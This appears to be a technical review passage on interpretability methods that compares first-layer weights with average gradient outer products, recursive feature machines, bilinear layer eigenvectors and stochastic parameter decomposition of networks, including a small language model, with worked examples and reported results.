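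Even if the ansatz holds exactly, the two diagonals may rank the features differently. Taking a root of a matrix shrinks large eigenvalues more than small ones, and each diagonal entry is a weighted sum of the eigenvalues.

Suppose a balanced linear network computes $y_1 = 2.12\,(x_1 + x_2)$ and $y_2 = 2x_3$. The AGOP, summed over the two outputs, has an eigenvalue of 9, whose eigenvector weights the first two inputs equally, and an eigenvalue of 4 for the third input. The table shows the diagonals.

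| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| First-layer weights, 2 layers | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| First-layer weights, 5 layers | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.32 |

The output is slightly more sensitive to $x_1$ than to $x_3$, but the first layer's weights rank $x_3$ first, and the gap widens with depth even though both networks compute the same function. To recover the correct order, one has to raise the whole neural feature matrix to the power $L$ before reading its diagonal.

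This problem doesn't arise for a linear network with one output. Its AGOP has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so its powers are all proportional to each other.

### Experiments with five linear layers

Tansley and colleagues tested the theory on networks with 20 inputs, two to five linear layers of 64 units, and a final layer of ReLUs. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which treats each matrix as a list of numbers and equals 1 when the lists are proportional. They computed the AGOP for only the linear part of the network, leaving out the ReLUs and the output weights. The experiments therefore test whether the theorem holds under realistic training, but not whether the first layer matches the gradients of the final output.

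In one five-layer example, the similarity was 0.915 before training and 1.000 after. The starting value was high for two reasons. With random weights, 64 units and 20 inputs, $W^\top W$ is fairly close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and its cosine similarity to the identity is typically about 0.87. Taking a fifth root of the AGOP also makes its eigenvalues more equal, which brings it closer to a multiple of the identity.

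The next table gives the similarities after training networks with five linear layers by stochastic gradient descent without momentum. The target depends on five directions in the input space. Each run took about 1.9 million steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, or about 192 units of time, so we can calculate how much imbalance should remain from the formula $e^{-2\lambda t}$.

| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Remaining imbalance | Cosine similarity |
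|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99.6% | 0.97 |
| 0.0001 | 96% | 0.97 |
| 0.001 | 68% | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 1.00 |

The last row supports the theorem. In the first two rows, the similarity is 0.97 even though nearly all the imbalance remains, so weight decay can't explain the high similarity. The learned part of the weights may have outgrown a fixed imbalance. A similarity of 0.97 is also not very far above the value for an untrained network.

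The similarity ended at 0.83 in the worst case they report, a five-layer network trained with momentum and very little weight decay on a target that depends on all 20 directions. This was lower than the similarity for the untrained five-layer network in the first example.

The results were similar with Adam and on MNIST. But strong weight decay doesn't always work. On a target built from bell-shaped functions, a decay of 0.01 drove all the weights towards zero and the network learned nothing.

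For networks with ReLUs in every layer, Tansley and colleagues ran a weaker test, comparing the singular values of $W_1^\top W_1$ with those of the target function's AGOP. They found that the first layer had learned the few directions that matter, and that it learned them more accurately with more data.

### A function for which no power works

Tansley and colleagues also give a simple nonlinear function that breaks the ansatz:

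$$f(x) = \max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2).$$

A network with two ReLU units and no biases can compute it exactly. Each unit takes one input, and all the nonzero weights equal 1, so the network's neural feature matrix is the identity.

Suppose the inputs fall in the four quadrants equally often. The gradient is $(1,1)$ when both inputs are positive, $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ when only one is, and zero when neither is. Averaging the four outer products gives

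$$A = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $A$ are 3/4 and 1/4. They stay unequal when raised to any positive power, so no such power of $A$ is proportional to the identity. Rescaling the two units doesn't make the matrices match, because the neural feature matrix still has zeros off the diagonal.

Yet the cosine similarity of the two matrices is $4/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.89. Smaller powers raise it further:

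| Power $\alpha$ | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.894 |
| 1/2 | 0.966 |
| 1/5 | 0.994 |
| 1/10 | 0.998 |

We can bring the similarity as close to 1 as we like by choosing a small enough power, even though the ansatz is false for every power. A high similarity is therefore weak evidence for the ansatz, especially if the researchers chose the power after seeing the result or if $W^\top W$ is close to the identity. This objection is weaker for the face experiments, where the matrices had a distinctive structure and the stated power was 1.

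The counterexample is weaker evidence against using weights as importance scores. The diagonals of both matrices correctly give the two inputs equal scores. However, the weights don't show that the two inputs often affect the output at the same time.

We can also make the ansatz true for this function by adding a third unit with incoming weights $(1,1)$ and an output weight of zero. This unit has no effect on the output, but it changes the neural feature matrix to $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$, which is proportional to $A$. Weight decay would remove such a unit, but the example shows that whether the ansatz holds depends on more than the function a network computes.

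The AGOP has a weakness of its own, which another of their examples brings out. Consider

$$f(x) = 0.1\cos(100x_1) + x_2,$$

with $x_1$ spread evenly between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The average squared gradient is 50 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. But no change to $x_1$ can move the output by more than 0.2, while moving $x_2$ from −1 to 1 moves it by 2. A gradient measures the response to very small changes, so a fast, shallow ripple can dominate the AGOP. Tansley and colleagues use functions of this kind to show that a model can predict almost perfectly while its AGOP looks nothing like that of the true function. Here the model $f = x_2$ would do.

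### Why training aligns weights with gradients

The AGOP contains the first layer's weights, so some similarity between the two matrices is automatic. In *Feature learning as alignment* (2024), Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala separate this part from what training adds. If $h = Wx$ is the output of the first layer, the chain rule gives $\nabla_x f = W^\top\nabla_h f$, and so

$$A = W^\top K W,$$

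where $K$ is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to $h$. If $K$ were the identity, the ansatz would hold exactly with a power of 1, whatever the weights were. One of the theorems in the 2022 preprint is of this kind. It assumes random later layers of unlimited width, and it holds for *any* first layer, including an untrained one.

In trained networks, $K$ is usually far from the identity. Beaglehole and colleagues trained a network on the target

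$$y = x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4 + x_4x_5 + x_5x_1,$$

with extra inputs that have no effect. The neural feature matrix and the AGOP both picked out the five relevant inputs, and their similarity was 0.93. They then replaced $K$ with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, and the similarity fell to 0.53. So in this network, sharing the matrix $W$ accounts for a similarity of about 0.53, and the rest depends on how the weights line up with $K$.

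The alignment comes from the form of the weight gradient. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the output with respect to $h$ on example $i$. A training step changes $W$ by a sum of terms, each a multiple of $g_i x_i^\top$, so the changes point along the vectors $g_i$. $K$ is the average of $g_i g_i^\top$, so it is large in the same directions.

Suppose two training examples have equal errors, with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and vectors $g_i$ equal to $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. After one step from zero weights, $W^\top W$ is proportional to $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$. If $K$ has hardly changed, $W^\top KW$ is proportional to $\mathrm{diag}(16,1)$. Both matrices give more weight to the first input coordinate, and their cosine similarity is 0.98. Raising the second matrix to the power 1/2 makes it proportional to the first.

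Beaglehole and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem about the changes in the weights since initialisation. They show that the first changes in the two matrices differ by one extra factor, an $n$ by $n$ matrix of the dot products $g_i\cdot g_j$ for all pairs of examples. For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and a very wide network with one hidden layer, the similarity of these first changes tends to 1. The theorem covers only the start of training, but in experiments on fully connected, convolutional and language networks, the changes in the weights consistently fit the ansatz better than the weights themselves did.

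To break the agreement on purpose, they also built datasets in which the extra factor points away from the directions the weights move in, and the similarity fell by about as much as their theory predicted. Large starting weights weaken the agreement too. On the task with five relevant inputs, $W^\top W$ then stayed close to the identity throughout ordinary training, so its diagonal gave every input nearly the same score. A training rule that keeps the first layer moving at a fixed speed restored the agreement, with a similarity close to 1 at every starting scale. How well the weights reflect the gradients therefore depends on the starting scale and the optimiser, which people explaining a finished network often don't know.

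### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, take a different approach and ask what must be true once training has stopped. Suppose the training loss includes weight decay of strength $\lambda$, and training has reached a point where the total gradient for $W$ is zero:

$$\lambda W + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial W} = 0,$$

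where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Multiplying by $W^\top$ and using the chain rule gives, for the first layer,

$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i \left(\nabla_x \ell_i\right)x_i^\top.$$

This formula holds for any network whose output depends on the input only through $Wx$, and it needs no exponent that depends on depth. A similar formula holds for deeper layers.

The diagonal of this equation is familiar. It reads

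$$\lVert w_j\rVert^2 = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial x_{ij}},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight vector of feature $j$. Apart from the factor $-1/\lambda$, the right-hand side is the average weight-times-gradient sum for the feature, the same number that Chan and colleagues record for their pairwise scales. Without weight decay, this sum is zero at the end of training and tells us nothing. With weight decay, it gives the same ranking as the lengths of the weight vectors. These two scores can't confirm each other, then, because at that point they are one score.

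The theorem also doesn't show that the weights are faithful, because it uses the gradient of the loss, which includes the network's remaining errors on the training examples. The AGOP uses only the gradient of the output.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues checked their formula on ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At convergence, it generally correlated more strongly with the neural feature matrices than the AGOP did. This is reassuring, but testing at convergence favours a formula that must hold at a stationary point. For most of training, the formula's correlation with $W^\top W$ was low, then rose sharply to nearly 1. The theorem therefore can't explain how features develop, which is the aim of the alignment account.

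They also built a case in which the ansatz fails badly. The target is

$$y = 0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4,$$

and the input is almost always $(1,1,0,0)$. Once in 100,000 examples, each input is instead 0, 1 or 2 at random. They trained a network with one hidden layer of squaring units. At the end, the cosine similarity between the AGOP and $W^\top W$ was below 0.068, while that of the new formula was 0.994.

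We can see why from the target. On the usual input, the gradient is $(0.02, 0.02, 0, 0)$. The last two entries are zero because the derivative of $x_3x_4$ with respect to either variable is the other variable, and both are zero. Averaged over all inputs, the squared gradient is about 24 times larger for $x_1$ than for $x_3$. But the network needs much larger weights to produce $x_3x_4$ than $0.02\,x_1x_2$. In the network with the smallest weights that computes this target exactly, the weights on $x_3$ have a squared length about 14 times larger than those on $x_1$.

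Both rankings describe the same network correctly. The gradients describe its behaviour on typical inputs, and the weights describe what it could do if $x_3$ and $x_4$ were nonzero, much like the rare timestamp in the previous section. (Weights and gradients can also agree while both rank an uninformative input highly.)

### Recursive Feature Machines

If the AGOP captures what a network learns, other models should be able to use it too. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this with kernel machines, which predict the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training example. An ordinary kernel machine uses a fixed measure of similarity and so learns no features. Their Recursive Feature Machine uses

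$$k_M(x,z) = \exp\!\left(-\gamma\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M(x-z)}\right),$$

where $M$ says how much differences in each feature, or combination of features, count. The method starts with $M$ equal to the identity and then repeats two steps:

1. Fit the kernel machine to the training data.
2. Compute the AGOP of the fitted model and use it, or a power of it, as the new $M$.

A feature that hardly affects the first model's output then has little effect on the next model's similarities. The method trains no layers by gradient descent, and $M$ has no factors to rescale.

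On 121 tabular datasets, the kernel with feature learning had an average accuracy of 85.37%, compared with 83.76% for the same kernel without feature learning and 79.37% for neural networks. It took 40 minutes to train, while the networks took five hours. On 12 face tasks, the top eigenvector of $M$ had a correlation above 0.99 with that of a neural network's first layer. Two very different models therefore depended on almost the same combination of pixels, which suggests that the combination reflects the data rather than an accident of training.

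The accuracy is not strong evidence for the AGOP in particular. Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced it with a matrix based on their own theorem and repeated the comparison on 120 of these datasets:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No feature learning | 83.71% |
| Updates from the AGOP | 85.10% |
| Updates from the convergence theorem | 85.22% |
| The same, averaged with the previous matrix | 84.99% |

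Learning a feature matrix helps, but these differences are too small to favour one rule over the other. Boix-Adsera and colleagues show that, for one family of kernels, the two rules have nearly the same form. Both add up contributions from pairs of training examples, weighted by how similar the pair is, and they differ only in how they measure similarity. In a test on modular arithmetic, the two measures were almost proportional, which may be why the ansatz often works.

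### Features that no single score can describe

Modular addition keeps the remainder after dividing a sum by the modulus, so with a modulus of 61, 40 plus 30 is 9. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, trained Recursive Feature Machines on such sums. Each input has 122 entries, 61 for each of the two numbers. In each set of 61, a 1 marks the number's value and the other entries are 0.

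The machine fits the training examples perfectly at every iteration. For about the first eight iterations it gets almost every new sum wrong, and then its accuracy rises quickly to 100%. Neural networks show the same delayed improvement, called grokking, which some researchers had thought was specific to gradient descent. Neither the training loss nor the early test loss predicts the rise, but the feature matrix improves steadily from the start.

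The final feature matrix has four blocks. In the two blocks that link the first number to the second, the entries are constant along diagonals that wrap around the edges, a pattern called circulant, so each entry depends only on the sum or the difference of the two numbers, modulo 61. Mallinar and colleagues report that neural networks learn similar patterns in their weights, and that these correlate strongly with the networks' AGOPs.

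In the idealised form they describe, all 122 diagonal entries of the feature matrix are equal, so a ranking of single inputs would be a 122-way tie. The tie is accurate, since no number matters more than any other in modular addition. But importance scores for single features would miss everything the model has learned about the task, because all of it is in the off-diagonal entries.

The exact values in the pattern don't seem to matter much either. Kernel machines also learned the task easily from random circulant features. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained their version and the original on the same examples, both reached perfect accuracy, but with different circulant matrices.

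### Wrong labels in the training data

The AGOP is computed from a model's gradients, so it also reflects the model's mistakes. In *K-Inverse-RFM*, Pasternak (2025) trained Recursive Feature Machines (RFMs) and neural networks on modular arithmetic with some training labels changed to wrong answers. With 32% of the labels wrong, the RFMs' accuracy on new examples was 68 percentage points lower than the networks'. The RFMs also did worse when some examples appeared more often than others.

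The features were at fault, since an ordinary kernel machine was almost perfectly accurate at every noise level tested when Pasternak gave it the first-layer outputs of a neural network trained with 16% wrong labels. Random circulant features also helped a great deal. A likely reason is that a machine that fits every training label exactly has to distort its function to fit the wrong ones. Its gradients then reflect those distortions as well as the arithmetic, so its AGOP describes the model faithfully but is a poor guide to the task.

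The modified method multiplies the labels by the inverse of the kernel matrix before fitting, so that all classes share the same features. It also averages the AGOP over several iterations, giving less weight to iterations with high training loss. On average, it closed 64% of the gap to neural networks on noisy addition and multiplication, and it performed comparably to them until about 14% of labels were wrong.

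Some of this gain may come from the modified machine's penalty on complex functions, which was 1,000 times stronger than the original's (0.01 against 0.00001). A stronger penalty alone makes a model less likely to fit wrong labels. Changing the labels also makes the feature matrix harder to interpret, because its gradients now belong to a function fitted to transformed labels instead of the original ones.

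## Bilinear layers and learned parameter components

The feature matrix of a model that has learned modular addition gives every input the same score, because the answer depends on pairs of inputs. In most networks, these pairs are hard to find in the weights because activation functions separate the layers. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using a layer with no activation function, whose weights directly determine how each pair of inputs interacts. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights of an ordinary trained network into learned parts, so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input.

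Analysing a bilinear layer gives directions in the layer's input, and parameter decomposition gives internal mechanisms, which are parts of the weights that each do one job. Neither approach was designed to rank input features.

### A layer that multiplies two sums

A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums for each hidden unit and multiplies them:

$$g(x) = (Wx)\odot(Vx),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Many current language models use a similar layer in which one of the two sums first passes through an activation function. Leaving that function out seems to cost little. Pearce and colleagues report the same loss for the same training time, and a slightly higher loss for the same amount of data.

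If a hidden unit has weights $w$ and $v$, its value is

$$(w^\top x)(v^\top x) = x^\top (wv^\top)\,x.$$

The matrix $wv^\top$ and its transpose give the same value, so we can replace both with their average, which is symmetric. To study one output of the network, we add up these averages over the hidden units, each multiplied by its weight $u_a$ in that output:

$$Q = \sum_a u_a\,\tfrac12\left(w_a v_a^\top + v_a w_a^\top\right).$$

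The output is then $x^\top Q x$. Because $Q$ is symmetric, it has orthogonal eigenvectors $q_i$ of length 1 and real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i^\top x)^2.$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern over the inputs. Its term is large when the input matches the pattern or its negative, and the sign of the eigenvalue determines whether a match raises or lowers the output.

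Suppose there are two inputs and one hidden unit, with $w = (1,0)$ and $v = (0,1)$. The output is $x_1x_2$, and

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix}0 & \tfrac12\\ \tfrac12 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors are proportional to $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalues $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, so

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

| Input | Term for (1, 1) | Term for (1, −1) | Output |
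|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Either input alone activates both patterns equally, and the two terms cancel. Only the combination has an effect.

If we multiply $w$ by ten and divide $v$ by ten, $Q$ stays the same. All bilinear layers that compute the same output have the same $Q$, because $Q$ is half the matrix of the output's second derivatives. $Q$ therefore passes the reparametrisation check that the factors of a Tucker layer fail.

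### Patterns for digits and clothes

Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Each network had a linear embedding of the image, a bilinear layer and a linear output layer. They computed $Q$ for each class and used the embedding weights to draw the eigenvectors of $Q$ as images.

The patterns are often easy to recognise. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors respond to the top horizontal stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors are less clear, but generally respond to signs that the digit isn't a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. On Fashion-MNIST, the leading patterns mostly pick out edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

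Each digit in the MNIST network has 512 eigenvalues, most of them close to zero. Pearce and colleagues kept only a handful of eigenvectors per digit and removed the rest from the trained network, which reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Because they did not retrain the network afterwards, this is good evidence that the leading eigenvectors are functionally important.

They also tried a task with a known answer, taken from a public interpretability challenge. The network had to decide whether an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. The original network wasn't bilinear, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. One eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and its eigenvector matched the target picture. The result is clear, but the task suits the method unusually well because the network had to compute almost exactly a squared match with a single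 pattern.

Predicting how the network responds to altered images is a harder test of the patterns. Pearce and colleagues used the weights alone to construct faint masks that match one pattern of a digit while avoiding its other leading patterns. Adding a mask for the digit 3 to the test images made the network misclassify many of them as 3s. Accuracy fell much more than when the same mask's pixels were shuffled. In a network trained without added noise, masks still worked when restricted to pixels at the edge of the image that were active in fewer than 1% of the examples. This network's sensitivity to those pixels was already visible in the eigenvectors.

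However, the pictures depend on an arbitrary choice, because the bilinear layer can undo a change in the embedding before it. Suppose the embedding in the two-input example multiplies $x_1$ by ten and the bilinear layer divides it by ten again. The output is still $x_1x_2$, and the eigenvectors inside the layer are still proportional to $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. But mapped back to the inputs, they become $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, which makes $x_1$ look far more important than $x_2$.

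We can avoid this by multiplying the embedding into $Q$ before computing the eigenvectors, which makes them patterns over the pixels. The problem may be small in practice, since the leading patterns from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

### Negation in a language model

A layer in the middle of a language model has no obvious outputs to study, unlike a classifier with one bilinear layer, whose outputs are its classes. Pearce and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are trained on the model's activations to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable concepts.

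In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one such direction is active on words like "not" and "never" and makes words like "good" and "safe" more likely to follow. Its $Q$ has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. The direction works much like the product $x_1x_2$. Neither a negative sentiment nor a negation activates it much alone, but together they do, which reverses the sentiment. An approximation using the two leading eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the direction's actual activation, or 0.76 at large activations.

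Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this example, but they also tested many other directions in three language models. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and most directions had a correlation above 0.75 with two. These figures include only inputs on which the direction was active, and correlations are generally lower on other inputs. So a few eigenvectors are better at describing how strongly a direction responds than when it responds.

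These results also depend on data as well as the weights, because the sparse autoencoders learn their directions from data. The eigenvectors of a middle layer are patterns over hidden activations, so relating them to words would require tracing them back through attention layers and earlier bilinear layers. Even two bilinear layers in a row give an output with products of four inputs, which a single matrix $Q$ can't describe.

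Another limitation is that eigenvectors are orthogonal, but the patterns a network uses may not be. Pearce and colleagues expect this to make the eigenvectors harder to interpret when many eigenvalues are large.

### Splitting the weights into components

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition doesn't require orthogonal parts or a special architecture. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and learn a set of components that add up to it:

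$$\theta \approx \sum_c P_c.$$

A component can include weights from any layer. There are infinitely many ways to split a vector into a sum, so training adds two more requirements. A few components should be enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input, and each component should be simple, meaning its weight matrices have low rank.

For each batch of inputs, the method scores every component, adds up the highest-scoring ones and runs the network with only those weights. It then adjusts the components to bring this output closer to the original. The score estimates how much the output would change without the component. For a network with one output $f$, the basic estimate is

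$$A_c(x) = \sum_j P_{c,j}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

This is another sum of weights times gradients, but it uses the gradient of the output instead of the gradient of the loss, so it doesn't vanish when the network fits its training data.

The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly as we remove the component, and this fails for a mechanism that spans two layers. Suppose

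$$f = w_2w_1x_1 + w_3x_2,$$

with all three weights equal to 1, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1.5$. Component A contains $w_1$ and $w_2$, and component B contains $w_3$.

| Component | Gradient score | Fall in output when removed |
|---|---|---|
| A ($w_1$ and $w_2$) | 2 | 1 |
| B ($w_3$) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The score counts the effect of component A twice, once for each layer, so it ranks A first even though removing B has a larger effect. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that gradients are also a poor guide where units are saturated.

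### Random ablation in place of gradients

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replace the gradient score with a direct test. They also had practical reasons for changing the earlier method, since each of its components takes as much memory as the whole network and its users have to choose in advance how many components should be active.

The new method splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts,

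$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top,$$

where $V_c$ is the pattern that a part responds to and $U_c$ is what it adds to the layer's output. There can be more parts than the rank of the matrix. For every part and every input $x$, a small auxiliary network predicts a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the part by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1. A part with importance 1 stays fully on, while a part with importance 0 can end up anywhere between off and fully on.

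Training pushes the output of this randomly weakened network towards the output of the original. It also penalises the importances, so a part should keep a high importance only if weakening it would change the output. Doubling $U_c$ and halving $V_c$ does not affect the test, because the test always acts on their product.

Removing all the unimportant parts at once would be a weaker test than multiplying each by its own random number between 0 and 1. Suppose a single weight of 1 is split into parts of 1, 3 and −3. Removing the last two together changes nothing because they cancel, so both would look unimportant. Multiplying them by separate random numbers typically leaves the weight about 1.2 away from its correct value. The decomposition then has to give both parts a high importance, which is penalised, or stop using them. The random scaling therefore deals with the kind of cancellation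 that complicated Li and Huang's overlapping modes.

The importances are still predictions, and their quality depends on the auxiliary network's input. In the 2025 method, the network receives only how strongly the part responds at that point. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that mentions a river bank and then a bank manager. A part that responds equally to both uses of "bank" would get the same importance at both, even if only the second affects the next word. The paper also cautions that ablations aren't truly causal, because removing one part changes how others interact.

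### Networks with known mechanisms

Both methods were tested on small networks whose mechanisms the researchers believed they knew. One network compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Usually only a few inputs are nonzero, so each column of the 2 by 5 weight matrix should be a separate mechanism that the network needs only when the corresponding input is nonzero. A singular value decomposition cannot find these five mechanisms, because a 2 by 5 matrix has at most two singular modes.

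A larger version compresses 40 inputs into 10 numbers. The table compares the learned parts with the true columns, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Network | Measure | Attribution-based | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 numbers | Direction | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 5 inputs, 2 numbers | Length | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 numbers | Direction | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 40 inputs, 10 numbers | Length | 0.935 | 1.010 |

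Both methods found the right directions, but the earlier, gradient-based method made the parts about 10% too short. It also failed when the network had an extra identity matrix in the middle, while the stochastic method still succeeded.

The next network has 100 inputs and 50 hidden units. It has to compute $x_i + \max(0, x_i)$ for each input, so each unit has to help process several inputs. Both methods split the hidden layer's input weights into 100 components, one for each input. Braun and colleagues checked their components by removing half of them. The output barely changed if they kept the components for the inputs that were present, and changed a lot if they didn't. Some components also partly handled a second input.

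The two methods disagreed about the weights *out of* the hidden layer. The gradient-based method again found about 100 components, while the stochastic one found a single block of rank 50 that was active for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues think the gradient-based result was wrong because the number of active components was badly chosen. They may well be right, but they were unsure of the true answer beforehand, so the experiment can't confirm the stochastic method for these weights.

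If the penalty on the importances is too strong, the stochastic method also comes close to the other answer, splitting the block into roughly one part per input. Bushnaq and colleagues have good reason to reject that version, since it reproduces the network's output poorly. Still, the number of mechanisms depends partly on how a user weighs simplicity against accuracy.

In the last group of networks, the hidden units are spread over two or three layers. The gradient-based method worked on two layers but worked poorly on more, while the stochastic method worked on three. Each part that the stochastic method finds lies in a single matrix, so researchers have to group the parts into mechanisms that span layers. This was easy here because they knew which parts belonged together.

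### A language model in 38,912 parts

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor to these methods and uses it to decompose a whole language model. The team trained a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, then split its 24 weight matrices (all except those that convert words to and from vectors) into 38,912 rank-one parts. Only about 10,000 parts were ever noticeably important, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text.

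The main change is that an optimiser now searches for the most damaging way to weaken the unimportant parts, in addition to the random tests. If 50 parts each add 0.1 to an output and another 50 each subtract 0.1, weakening all 100 at random typically changes the output by about 0.3. The optimiser could change it by 5 by removing only the 50 parts that subtract.

The next table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column gives the fraction of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

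| Parts in use | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With about 2% of the active parts, the model predicts text as well as it did 12% of the way through training. That is impressive for so few parts, but much of what it learned later is missing.

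The results of the adversarial test were less favourable. This test searches for damaging combinations, and it can fully remove only parts with an importance of 0. After 20 steps of searching, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, which means the predictions had been destroyed. So a low importance shows that a part is unnecessary in typical combinations, but not that it is unnecessary in all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable.

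They also distinguish a part's importance from its activation, which is how strongly it responds at that point in the text. A part can respond strongly but have no effect on the output if later layers suppress it. Many of the weight-based scores in earlier sections measure something closer to activation.

The method can find mechanisms that are spread over several attention heads. Attention layers move information between positions in a text, using several heads in parallel. Researchers often treat each head as a unit, as Kim did when ranking heads for removal. In the second layer of this model, one part of the query weights and one part of the key weights together direct attention to recent words. Both parts are spread over several heads, so a ranking of single heads would divide this mechanism between them. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent words, while removing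 most other query parts had little effect.

The number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original. Transcoders, which replace a layer with many rarely active units, used more units whenever more were available. This suggests that the number of parts in use reflects the network rather than the number available, though it doesn't rule out the effect of the penalty seen in the small networks. The new method reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders for a given number of active parts, but that clear lead disappeared when the methods were trained on matching objectives.

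Decomposing all of a network's weights takes a lot of compute. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore decompose only the weights needed for chosen inputs and leave the rest in one large component. For example, they extracted a submodel that handles only CSS, the code that styles web pages.

### Contributions instead of weights

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, leave the weights whole and decompose what the hidden units do. A hidden unit's contribution to an output $y$ depends on both its activation and the effect of that activation. The simplest version is

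$$h_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j},$$

where $h_j$ is the unit's activation. If we rescale a ReLU unit, its activation and gradient change by opposite factors and the contribution stays the same, unlike Moon's scores for hidden units.

In their main experiments, Melander and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of steps so that the contributions add up to the output. They applied it to ResNet-50 and 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The output was the score of the class the network ranked first. For each layer, they made a table of how much each channel contributed to the output for each image. A channel is a group of units that apply the same filter at different positions. They then used a sparse autoencoder to factorise the table into modes, which are groups of channels that tend to contribute together. For comparison,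 they factorised the activations in the same way.

The contribution modes corresponded to particular classes more closely than the activation modes did. The method itself partly produces this difference, because the contributions use the gradient of the predicted class, which is usually the correct one. The activations contain no information about which output the gradient came from.

The ablation tests are more convincing. For the class "black widow", Melander and colleagues removed 2% of a layer's channels, chosen from the two most relevant modes. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes hardly changed. Keeping only the selected channels left a network that could recognise little except black widows.

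Across all 1,000 classes, channels chosen from contribution modes worked better in both tests than channels chosen from activation modes, and eliminating a class took fewer of them. The autoencoders reproduced the two tables about equally well (average $R^2$ of 0.85 and 0.84), so a better fit doesn't explain the difference. The advantage more likely comes from including the effect on the output. Choosing channels by their average contribution to a class, without any factorisation, would test how much the modes themselves add.

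In a vision transformer, contribution modes again worked better than activation modes, but removing channels was less effective than in ResNet-50. Melander and colleagues treated the transformer's image patches like positions in a convolutional layer, and they suggest that another way of combining the patches may work better.

### From parts to input features

| Method | What it ranks | What a ranking of input features would also need |
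|---|---|---|
| Bilinear eigenvectors | Directions in the layer's input | The way the data vary, and a path back to the network's input |
| Parameter decomposition | Internal mechanisms, for each input | The effect of each feature through each part |
| Contribution decomposition | Groups of hidden channels | The gradient from those channels to the pixels |

For a fully connected first layer with output $y = Wx$ plus offsets, this conversion is simple. Part $c$ of the weights adds

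$$\left(U_c^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\right)V_c$$

to the input gradient. If we add this up over all the parts, we get back the ordinary input gradient, which we could have computed without a decomposition. The decomposition doesn't improve the overall ranking of input features, but it can show *which* mechanism makes a feature matter.

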